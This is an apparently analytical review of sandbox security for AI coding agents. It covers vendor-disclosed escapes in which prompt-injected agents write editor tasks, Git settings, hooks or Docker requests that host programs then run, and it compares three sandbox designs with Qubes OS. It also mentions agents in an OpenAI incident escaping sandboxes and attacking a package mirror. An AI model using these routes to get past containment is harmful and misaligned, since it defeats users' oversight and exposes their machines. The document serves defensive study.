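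*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) divides the boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, which files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. It argues that many products restrict the agent's own process but neglect the programs that read its files.

### Pillar Security's findings

The three researchers wrote for Pillar Security, which published their findings as a series in July 2026. They had spent several months testing four products: Cursor, a code editor built around AI; OpenAI's Codex; Google's Gemini CLI; and Google's Antigravity editor. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or treated it as safe. An attacker could start the process by hiding instructions in a project's documentation, a bug report or a software package.

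Pillar sells a product that watches for this sequence of events on employees' computers, so it benefits if companies think their sandboxes are inadequate. In November it announced that Vanta, which sells compliance software, would acquire it. Still, the vendors accepted nearly all of the findings as real, even when they disagreed about their importance.

| What went wrong | Product | Vendor's response |
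|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers | Antigravity | Valid, but downgraded as difficult to exploit |
| The agent wrote a task that the editor later ran | Antigravity | Valid, but downgraded as difficult to exploit |
| The agent wrote automation settings that the editor trusted | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The agent changed the project's Python interpreter, which an editor extension then ran | Cursor | Fixed |
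| The agent put Git settings where the sandbox's rules did not protect them | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| A command counted as safe because of its name | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| The agent could control Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Three different answers |

Pillar sorts the seven findings into four kinds of failure. One is the denylist, a policy that permits whatever it does not forbid. Antigravity's sandbox on Macs used one. An operating system offers so many services that the sandbox's developers were unlikely to think of every dangerous one, and the researchers found a route they had missed. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI instead block everything by default and allow what the agent needs. This is safer, but legitimate tools can fail until someone notices what they need and allows it.

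Four of the seven findings involve project settings that amount to code. In Antigravity, for example, the agent could add a task to the project's editor settings, and the editor later ran it outside the sandbox. This worked even in Secure Mode. One of Cursor's flaws came from its support for automation settings in Claude Code's format. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, reports that Cursor trusted these settings even when its own agent had written them. Cursor's advisory rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10.

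Codex's own flaw was in its list of commands that could run without the user's approval. The list included a Git command that normally just displays information. But many Git commands have options that make them write files or start other programs, and Codex approved the command by name without checking how the agent was using it. A stricter check would have to account for each command's options, which is laborious for a program as complicated as Git. Removing the command from the list would be simpler but would interrupt users more often.

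Most of Cursor's users were probably safe by the time Pillar published, because version 3.0 had come out more than three months earlier, on April 2. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) reports that version 3.0 also fixed two sandbox flaws that a different team, Cato AI Labs, had found. Both flaws received scores of 9.8.

Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study of agent security because they considered these agents more tightly controlled than general-purpose agents like OpenClaw. Pillar's results suggest the difference is smaller than they assumed, at least for coding agents that run on a developer's own computer.

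### Docker's control socket

The fourth kind of failure involves local services, which are background programs that do work for other programs. Docker is the most important example for developers. Its service builds and runs containers, and other programs control it through a Unix socket. Docker warns in its security documentation that the service needs root privileges by default and that only trusted users should control it.

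Anyone who controls the Docker service can ask it to share host directories with a container. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, an entry in a security checklist, explains that Docker can do this without restricting the container's ability to change them. On Linux, access to the Docker socket is therefore roughly equivalent to root access on the host. On a Mac, Docker runs its containers in a virtual machine, which limits the damage somewhat. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), the official record of Cursor's flaw, describes access to the user's home directory and the ability to run commands with the user's privileges. For most developers, that still includes nearly everything an attacker would want to steal.

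The agent's sandbox does not help because Docker is a separate program that carries out the agent's requests with its own permissions. OpenAI's package mirror created a similar problem on the network, since it had the internet access that the agents lacked.

Developers leave the socket reachable because agents often need containers. A project's tests may require a database that normally runs in a container, or the agent may have to build and test a container itself. Datadog, a monitoring company, advises administrators to remove untrusted users' access to Docker, but notes that this restricts ordinary users' ability to build and run containers.

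Even sandbox developers have shared the Docker socket with agents by default. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox for coding agents that did so until July 25, 2026. That morning, someone reported that this gave the agent effective root access to the host. The developer confirmed the problem and, the same day, released a version that shares the socket only if the user asks for it. Users who need Docker have to enable sharing, which carries the same risk as before.

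Lisichkin sent the same Docker finding to the makers of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, and *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes their different answers. Cursor agreed that its agent should not be able to control Docker from inside the sandbox, rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to give it a public vulnerability number. The Gemini CLI team said that its documentation already explained the risk. Pillar's summary of the series lists the Docker issue as fixed, which is accurate only for Cursor.

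OpenAI argued that Codex blocks such sockets unless the user specifically allows them. If so, its classification is reasonable, because the user has made a choice. But Lisichkin describes turning on network access in general, which many people would do just to install packages, with little reason to expect that it also gave the agent control of Docker. The two descriptions may refer to different versions, since OpenAI was explaining its current permissions. Gemini CLI's answer is weaker, because documentation can only help users who have read it.

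A sandbox can instead give each agent its own copy of Docker. Docker Sandboxes does this inside each microVM, according to a developer article from Starknet, a blockchain project. The agent can start containers for a complicated project but cannot reach programs on the host. This uses more memory and disk space than sharing one copy, but that is probably acceptable for most developers who run only an agent or two.

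The agent's work still has to return to the host, and copying it out of Docker Sandboxes has not always been safe. Imperva's *CopyEscape* reports a flaw in the copy commands for both the sandboxes and ordinary Docker containers. The flaw put host files at risk, including the settings a shell loads when the user opens a terminal, so a routine copy could lead to the attacker's code running on the host.

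### Settings read before the user agrees

Many developer tools ask whether the user trusts a folder before they run anything from it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user answered. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change. The repository's settings contained an attacker's command for Claude Code to run automatically. Claude Code read those settings at startup and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

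Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's acceptance before reading or running anything in the project's settings. At most, this slightly delays honest users. Anthropic also advises other developers to be as suspicious of a newly opened project as of a request from the internet. The advice applies to any agent program that runs on the host, including Claude Cowork's agent loop, which Anthropic moved there.

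These were plain implementation flaws, because the product asked for consent but did not wait for it. The problems Pillar found are harder to fix by waiting for consent. A user may trust a folder for good reasons, and the agent may add dangerous settings an hour later. The user's earlier consent then covers settings they have never seen. A program could ask again whenever the settings change, but in an active project they may change several times a day.

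Changes to the project folder can also affect the agent itself. Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions from the project at the start of each session. Anthropic warns that if an attacker's instructions get into such a file, the agent will load them every time it starts. Deleting the sandbox after each task does not remove them if the project folder survives.

Plugins raise a similar problem, because the version someone approved may not be the version that runs. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot that the security startup AIR disclosed in September 2026. Plugin marketplaces identify each reviewed version by a cryptographic fingerprint. The agents requested the right version but never checked that the code they received matched it. Adding that check should not take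 anything away from users.

### Editors connected to a remote machine

A developer could avoid many of these problems by running Git, the build tools and most of the editor in the guest virtual machine alongside the agent, leaving only the editor's window on the host.

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, supports this through an extension called Remote - SSH. According to Microsoft's *Use the Remote*, the extension installs a server on the other machine and connects the local editor to it. The developer can browse files, debug programs and use automatic completion much as if the project were local. Commands and most extensions run on the remote machine, so the host doesn't need a copy of the source code.

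However, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Remote*, the extension's official page, warns that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on the user's local machine. It tells users to connect only to secure machines they trust, with owners they trust. This advice is a poor fit for a coding agent's virtual machine, which the developer owns but uses because the agent inside might turn hostile.

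The security company Calif encountered this risk while testing a client's defences. According to its *Vibe Hacking*, the testers found a way into the internal network because a developer was using Cursor to work remotely on a server. Cursor is based on Visual Studio Code and inherited the extension's weakness. Calif believes the same route probably affects other editors based on Visual Studio Code, and that many developers misunderstand the risk despite Microsoft's warning.

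The extension also changes the remote machine more than some users may expect. *VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a blog post from the cloud company Fly.io, compares it with a similar feature in the editor Emacs, which uses programs already on the remote machine. Visual Studio Code instead downloads its own software there, which can edit any file, open shells and keep itself running. Those powers matter little in a disposable guest, where the agent may already have root, so the connection back to the host is the bigger concern.

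A plain terminal connection is narrower, since the host mainly has to display text, but developers who use it lose the editor's completion, navigation and debugging features. They can instead edit a separate copy on the host and exchange changes through Git. They then have to review the agent's settings files before any host program reads them.

### Sandbox failures or misplaced trust

Google's response to Pillar raises the question of who should be responsible for these risks. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. Google praised the reports' quality but did not patch the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the technology site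 Neowin.

Google's view has some merit. Developers who build and run a stranger's project are already running the stranger's code. An attacker who controls the repository can add harmful settings or source code without an AI agent. Programmers knew about this risk long before coding agents existed, which is why editors ask users whether they trust a project.

But trusting a repository can be routine and reasonable. Sonar, a code-analysis company that studied flaws in Visual Studio Code, points out that most of them require some user action, but that developers do these things all the time, such as opening a folder. A harmful instruction may also come from outside the repository. A developer may be right to trust a colleague's project, but the agent may then read a malicious web page.

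Limiting the damage when an agent follows bad instructions is also one of the main reasons to have a sandbox, so it is hard to see what a sandbox is for if its maker excludes those cases. Antigravity's agent could write a task and have the editor run it outside the sandbox, so users did not get the protection they would reasonably have expected. The same is true of Cursor's settings flaws, which Cursor fixed. The difficulty of an attack can justify giving a flaw a lower score, but it is a weak reason to leave the flaw unrepaired.

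Pillar's researchers go too far when they write that if an agent can write the future inputs of other systems, "it was never sandboxed in the first place." By that standard nobody could sandbox a useful coding agent, because the code it writes is also a future input, which developers eventually run, often on the host and without reading every line. A sandbox that leaves this risk open can still stop an agent from deleting the user's photographs or installing a hidden program.

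Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that Pillar considers the findings a fundamental trust issue rather than a classic sandbox escape, despite the series' title. Each description fits some of the cases. In Antigravity, the sandbox itself failed because of its denylist. In most of the others, the file channel worked as built but gave the agent too much authority, because vendors had allowed it to write files without considering which host programs would act on them.

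### Permission prompts and their cost

Cohen and colleagues recommend that products ask for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes anything that host programs run automatically. Users approve about 93% of Claude Code's prompts, which suggests that they may not examine such requests carefully. Claude Code originally let its agent read files freely but asked users before the agent wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users paid less attention as these prompts accumulated.

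Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic has not published how many requests a careful reader should have refused.

Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code. Inside it, the agent can write to the project folder without asking, but has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. This is more convenient for users, and may be safer if they read the remaining prompts more carefully, though Anthropic does not report whether they did. However, prompts fell partly because the agent can write freely to the project folder, and most of Pillar's attacks needed only that permission and a host program that trusted what the agent wrote.

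Experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. This may be a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood its task. It is less useful against a dangerous settings file, which may look like routine work when the agent writes it and have no effect until another program reads it.

Approval prompts can fail to protect even an attentive user. Docker, which sells a competing sandbox, describes an earlier Cursor flaw that let hidden instructions make the agent silently change the environment in which later commands ran. The developer would see an accurate request to run a harmless command, but approving it would run the attacker's code instead. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

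NVIDIA recommends in its guidance on agent sandboxes that users approve each action that would break the isolation rules. It considers a single approval for many later actions inadequate. This makes sense if such actions are rare, but if an agent needs several an hour, the prompts will probably become as routine as Claude Code's were.

A product could keep approval requests rare by asking only when the agent changes settings that a host program executes. Setting up a new project would still require several approvals because it involves creating these settings files. The product would also need a complete list of the files to protect, and Cursor's Git flaw shows that a list based on file locations can easily miss one. Editors and other host tools could help by refusing to run settings that have changed since the user last approved them. However, their developers would have to agree to this,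 and many wrote their tools assuming that only people edit a project's settings.

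## Three 2026 designs for agent sandboxes

Three papers from October and November 2026 describe complete sandboxes for AI agents that trade different amounts of convenience for a smaller attack surface. SideKernel is for Mac developers who might otherwise use no sandbox, so it shares a lot with the host. KVM-Agent, the subject of *Coding Agents in KVM*, shares much less and assumes an attacker may already have root in the guest. Airlock sends the agent's file and network requests to a second virtual machine, so the host no longer serves them.

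### How many developers use a sandbox

Prasakis ran the informal survey of sandbox use before building SideKernel. It reached 80 people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 were using a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one.

Prasakis suspects that the true rate of sandbox use is well below the survey's 38%, because a third of the agent users surveyed worked in security. But the figure also depends on what counts as a sandbox. Seven of the 35 people who had "never used one" said that their coding agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, nearly half of the agent users were running some kind of sandbox.

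The 35 who didn't use a sandbox could give several reasons. Twenty-one had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. This slightly weakens the case for a project about usability, since most of these people hadn't got far enough to find a sandbox inconvenient. Turning on a sandbox by default in the coding agents they already use might reach more of them.

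Responses from the 33 current and former users make a stronger case for easier sandboxes. Eight complained about setting up their tools and logins from scratch, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

### SideKernel's shared project folder

A developer starts SideKernel by typing one command in a project folder. SideKernel then creates a new microVM using Apple's Virtualization framework and gives it read-write access to the folder through virtio-fs. Prasakis acknowledges that sharing a folder automatically seems to go against normal security practice, but argues that it matches what users expect, since Claude Code also works in the current folder when it runs directly on the host.

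If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it can request a copy, and the user approves or refuses in a window outside the guest. The clipboard carries text in both directions, and users can paste screenshots into a Claude session.

SideKernel also connects the guest's network ports to the Mac automatically, so if the agent starts a web server, the developer can open the page in the Mac's browser. A hostile agent could use the same feature to offer a malicious service to programs on the host. Prasakis lists this as an accepted risk, along with the agent's ability to read, change or destroy anything in the project folder.

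The user can block all outbound traffic except to Anthropic's API, which Claude needs to work. Turning the block off requires the user's approval. The user can't yet allow specific other sites, so to let the agent install one package, they have to give it access to the whole internet.

The remaining destination is the one an attacker used to take files out of Claude Cowork. SideKernel keeps the user's Claude credentials on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. This design would prevent the same theft only if the proxy also overwrote any other key the agent supplied.

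The control channel is a terminal session over vsock. Before the guest starts, SideKernel copies in the user's Claude plugins and other settings so the agent behaves as it does on the Mac. The "save" command keeps newly installed software for future sessions.

Prasakis lists no risk for the save command, but the command runs inside the guest and affects later sandboxes. If the agent can run it without approval, an attacker could save a malicious program in one project that would still be present in the next. That would undo much of the benefit of starting each session with a new microVM.

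To evaluate SideKernel, Prasakis compared it with four other sandboxes on 23 tests of whether a product had a particular feature.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel's high score is to be expected, because Prasakis based the tests on the problems SideKernel was built to solve and also ran them. Prasakis acknowledges this bias and would have preferred a study with several users. The tests are still useful. They showed, for example, that none of the five products notified programs in the guest when someone edited a shared file on the host, so a tool that rebuilds a website after each edit might miss the developer's changes.

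The tests did not measure security. The symbolic link test checked that a link to another file in the shared folder worked, but not that the sandbox blocked links leading out of the folder, which is where Docker's file server failed in September. SideKernel has not had a formal security review. Prasakis argues that it is safer because the agent cannot reach the host's kernel directly. That is a good general argument for microVMs, but it is little evidence that SideKernel's own file sharing, port forwarding and proxy are secure.

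### How work enters and leaves KVM-Agent

Nagashima's KVM-Agent, which runs a full Ubuntu desktop in a QEMU virtual machine, is stricter about files. Nagashima gave the guest no access to host directories or the host's container service, and no direct control of physical devices, because a compromised guest could use any of these to gain the host's privileges.

Without a shared folder, the agent has to transfer files over the network. It can download a repository from GitHub and upload its changes with an access token. Nagashima recommends a token that expires and covers only that project's repositories, and GitHub rules that require a person to review changes to important branches.

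The host can also connect to the guest over SSH. Each virtual machine has its own recovery key, and the private half stays on the host. KVM-Agent disables a common SSH feature that would let the guest use the host's other login keys. The host quarantines any files the user retrieves from the guest, but the user still has to check any code in them before running it.

The full desktop lets developers run their editor and build tools inside the guest, so a malicious settings file affects only the guest. SideKernel provides a terminal instead, so its users are likely to open the shared folder with editors on the Mac, which exposes them to the problems that Pillar Security found.

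KVM-Agent's shared clipboard is an exception to this caution. Nagashima wants users to keep their passwords and account recovery codes on the host, so when a program in the guest needs to log in, the user copies its login address to the host's browser and signs in there. The guest then receives a token. Nagashima found this convenient enough to justify the risk to anything else the user copies.

A one-way clipboard might be a better compromise. The login address only has to travel from the guest to the host, so the guest doesn't need to read the host's clipboard. Users could no longer paste error messages or code into the guest, which many developers do often. They would still have to check the address, because a hostile guest could supply a link to a fake login page.

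Tokens inside the guest also remain a risk, because deleting the virtual machine does not cancel stolen tokens. The user has to revoke them from a trusted device. Nagashima also suggests using plans with firm spending limits, because a budget alert does not stop an agent from running up charges.

KVM-Agent can send long builds and tests to virtual machines on other computers, which is useful for a small laboratory with old hardware. The main guest needs root access to these virtual machines, so anyone who takes over the main guest can control them too. Nagashima advises keeping all of these virtual machines on the same project.

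KVM-Agent has narrow file channels but uses a large monitor, QEMU. QEMU can provide the graphical desktop that Firecracker's short device list rules out, but an agent escaped from it in the Trail of Bits test. Nagashima lists virtualization flaws among the remaining risks. If the main worry is an agent deleting the wrong files, leaving out the shared folder probably matters more than QEMU's size, but the choice of monitor matters a lot against an agent that is good at finding software flaws.

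Nagashima's evidence comes mostly from using KVM-Agent. The research team ran it in four projects, including its own next version, and found it manageable to maintain. The paper's performance figures come from other people's studies, including one in which the Linux kernel compiled under KVM at about 96% of the speed of the same hardware without virtualization. Nagashima has not yet measured KVM-Agent's own speed or setup time, or tested whether the host and network controls hold when an attacker fully controls the guest. The paper leaves this to future work, so the main security claim currently rests on reasoning about the design.

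### Copying files in Qubes OS

Long before coding agents existed, Qubes OS showed that people could work without shared folders. This desktop operating system, built on Xen, runs a user's programs in separate virtual machines called qubes. A user might have one qube for work, another for banking and a third for opening suspicious attachments. The administrative machine, dom0, controls the others.

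Qubes OS's *How to copy and move files* describes the usual procedure for copying a file between qubes. The user right-clicks the file, chooses to copy it to another qube, and selects the destination in a dom0 window. The file arrives in a folder named after the source qube, and the user can move it from there.

The copying service follows a policy stored in dom0. According to Qubes OS's *Qrexec*, the policy can allow a request, refuse it or ask the user, and it refuses any request that no rule covers. A rule can name the sending qube, the receiving qube and the service, so a user could let a development qube send files to one testing qube but nowhere else. The documentation recommends writing precise rules instead of prompting users too often, because users make fewer mistakes when they have fewer decisions.

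Early versions of Qubes's file-copying service moved files on a virtual disk, which they attached first to the sending qube and then to the receiving one. This was slow, and the receiving qube's kernel had to interpret a disk that a hostile qube might have prepared. The current service sends files in a much simpler format. Qubes OS's *Inter-qube file copying (qfilecopy)* says that about 100 lines of code interpret the incoming data, and that the operating system confines the receiving program to the folder for incoming files.

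Even this narrow channel has had a serious flaw. When dom0 copies a file to a qube, the qube sends back a confirmation, which may report an error and name the affected file. Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 118* (2026), published in August, disclosed that dom0 used this name in an error message without first making it safe. If the user copied a file from dom0 to a malicious qube, the qube could inject a command into dom0 and take over the whole system. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 7.9 (high) in *CVE-2026-82636* (2026). Version 4.3.22 of the affected dom0 package fixes it.

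The flaw was in the code that displayed the message. The equivalent tool in ordinary qubes handled error messages differently and was safe. A designer might easily overlook this path because the user was sending a file to the untrusted qube, but the confirmation still carried data back.

Qubes's experience with file names shows how hard it is to make a channel stricter. Version 4.2.0 began to reject names with non-Latin characters and certain symbols, because some programs handle unusual names unsafely. Qubes OS's *Copying and moving files between qubes is less restrictive* explains that users responded by packing their files into archives before copying them. This was much riskier than allowing the original names, because the receiving qube had to unpack an untrusted archive. Version 4.2.2, released in July 2024, accepts the names again by default, but users can restore the stricter rule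 through the policy (Qubes OS, 2024).

Qubes also offers an alternative to KVM-Agent's shared clipboard. The user copies text within one qube, presses a second key combination to place it on a global clipboard, presses a third in the receiving qube and then pastes as usual. Qubes clears the global clipboard once the text reaches the receiving qube, so other qubes cannot read it later. Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text* says the procedure becomes fast with practice. However, a malicious qube may be able to open a window at the right moment and receive the text instead.

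SecureDrop Workstation, a Qubes-based system that journalists use to read documents from anonymous sources, restricts sharing further and, by default, does not let users copy text between qubes. SecureDrop's *Managing clipboard access* warns that even plain-looking text may exploit a flaw in the program that receives it.

A coding agent fits Qubes's model only partly. The copying guide advises users to move data only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones, because opening a file from an untrusted qube might trigger a flaw. An agent's work normally has to move in the opposite direction. Qubes can limit where the agent's files arrive and which qube sends them, but a developer using the code must either keep running it in an untrusted qube or decide when to trust it.

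### Airlock's second virtual machine

Dom0 is a single point of failure in Qubes, as the August flaw showed. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to enforce an agent's restrictions even if an attacker controls both the agent's guest and the host's operating system. OpenAI's reports of agents escaping their sandboxes partly motivated the design.

Airlock gives each agent two virtual machines. The workload machine contains the agent and its tools. The Airlock machine contains the user's credentials, the connections to the disk and network, and the programs that check the agent's requests. Both are confidential virtual machines, meaning that the processor and its firmware prevent the host from reading or altering their private memory.

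When the machines start, each gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by a fingerprint of its initial software. If the policies match, the firmware sets aside a region of memory that only these two machines can use and removes any memory that the workload machine shared with the host. Neither machine can change its policy afterwards.

The workload machine keeps only two devices for outside communication, a modified virtio-fs for files and a modified virtio vsock device for sockets. To open a file, the workload's kernel writes a request into the shared memory, and the firmware signals the Airlock machine. A file server there checks the request against the user's rules, fetches the file from its own disk and writes the reply into the shared memory. The host does not handle the request, the reply or the signals.

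Network connections follow a similar route. A small program in the workload machine intercepts the agent's connection request and passes it to a supervisor in the Airlock machine. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request, then opens the connection itself. It replaces the agent's fake credentials with real ones when the policy allows. An agent with root could remove the intercepting program, but its only route to the network would still be through the supervisor. The supervisor comes from OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for controlling agents. Users send their instructions through an OpenShell gateway that also runs in the Airlock machine.

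The system can also keep records in a Microsoft-run ledger that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Each new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has stored a record of it. An attacker who later took over the Airlock machine could not erase that record, unlike the logs inside KVM-Agent's guest.

### What Airlock's users must trust

Airlock reduces the need to trust the host but requires trust in the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine. That machine has its own Linux kernel, the supervisor, the file server and the program that applies the file rules. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code across the system, 629 of them in the firmware.

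The file server still has to interpret requests from a hostile guest, which has caused trouble in several other products. A serious flaw in the server could give an attacker the user's credentials and an unrestricted network connection, but not direct access to the host's files. This design resembles Wojtczuk's proposal to put each device emulator in its own small virtual machine.

The host still supplies memory and processor time, so it can slow or stop the agent. The workload machine also contacts the host's virtual machine monitor when it looks up its devices' settings. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a guest working with a malicious host could use these contacts to pass small amounts of data. The contacts also leave the host with some attack surface, though much less than if it served every file and packet.

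Airlock does not guarantee that an agent will use an approved service properly. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents attacked a package mirror they had permission to contact, so Airlock alone would not have closed the main route. It could, however, have preserved better evidence of which agent connected to the mirror.

### Airlock's hardware and speed

Airlock needs processors with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, and no commercial processor supported it when the paper was written. Abdollahi and colleagues used QEMU to emulate the feature and check that Airlock worked. To estimate its speed, they used a low-cost Radxa board running software that imitates the missing hardware. Hiding all signals from the host will also require a newer type of interrupt controller. Adapting Airlock to Intel's and AMD's forms of confidential computing would require those companies' cooperation.

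File access had an overhead of at most 14% in most tests. The exception was a program that, as databases often do, waited after every small write until the data was safely on disk. Its throughput fell by 35%, and a typical write took two and a half times as long. Socket connections between the two machines were faster than the baseline for short messages, but carried 51% to 70% less data per second in large transfers.

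Abdollahi and colleagues also ran OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The average task took 85.7 seconds without Airlock and 91.4 seconds with it, an increase of 7%. Airlock slowed local work by 33%, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Recording the agent's actions in the ledger raised the average to 95 seconds.

The 7% figure is approximate because the agent took different steps each time. On disk-heavy tasks, the agent finished slightly sooner with Airlock. The researchers did not check whether its answers were correct. Their baseline was also a confidential virtual machine, so the comparison measures the overhead of adding the second machine, not that of moving an agent from an ordinary virtual machine to Airlock. A developer who compiles large programs locally would probably notice the slowdown more than someone whose agent mainly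 calls a model.

These experiments show that the prototype works and give a reasonable first estimate of its overhead. The claim that it can contain a fully compromised agent is based on an analysis of the design. None of the three papers reports an attempt to break its own sandbox. Trying to do so would be a useful next step, now that agents can do much of the work.

### The designs compared

| | SideKernel | KVM-Agent | Airlock | Qubes OS |
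|---|---|---|---|---|
| File channel | Writable project folder; copies of other files with approval | Copies over SSH or through an online repository | File server in the Airlock machine, with rules for each path | Individual copies through a service governed by policy |
| Network channel | Internet access, or only Anthropic's API; automatic access to guest ports from the Mac | Open internet by default; optional limits on the host | Approved destinations through the supervisor | Depends on how the user configures each qube |
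| Control channel | Terminal over vsock; two-way clipboard | Desktop and SSH; shared clipboard | OpenShell gateway in the Airlock machine | Dom0, with a policy for requests between qubes; deliberate clipboard copying |
| What the user must trust | macOS, Apple's virtualization software and SideKernel's programs on the host | The host's Linux system, KVM, QEMU and management tools | The processor, firmware and Airlock machine | Xen, dom0 and the services that handle requests |
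| What the user gives up | Protection for the project folder, and filtering by site | A live shared folder, direct use of a graphics processor, and memory for a full desktop | Use of today's commercial processors, some speed, and direct file sharing with the host | Shared folders and quick copying between all programs |
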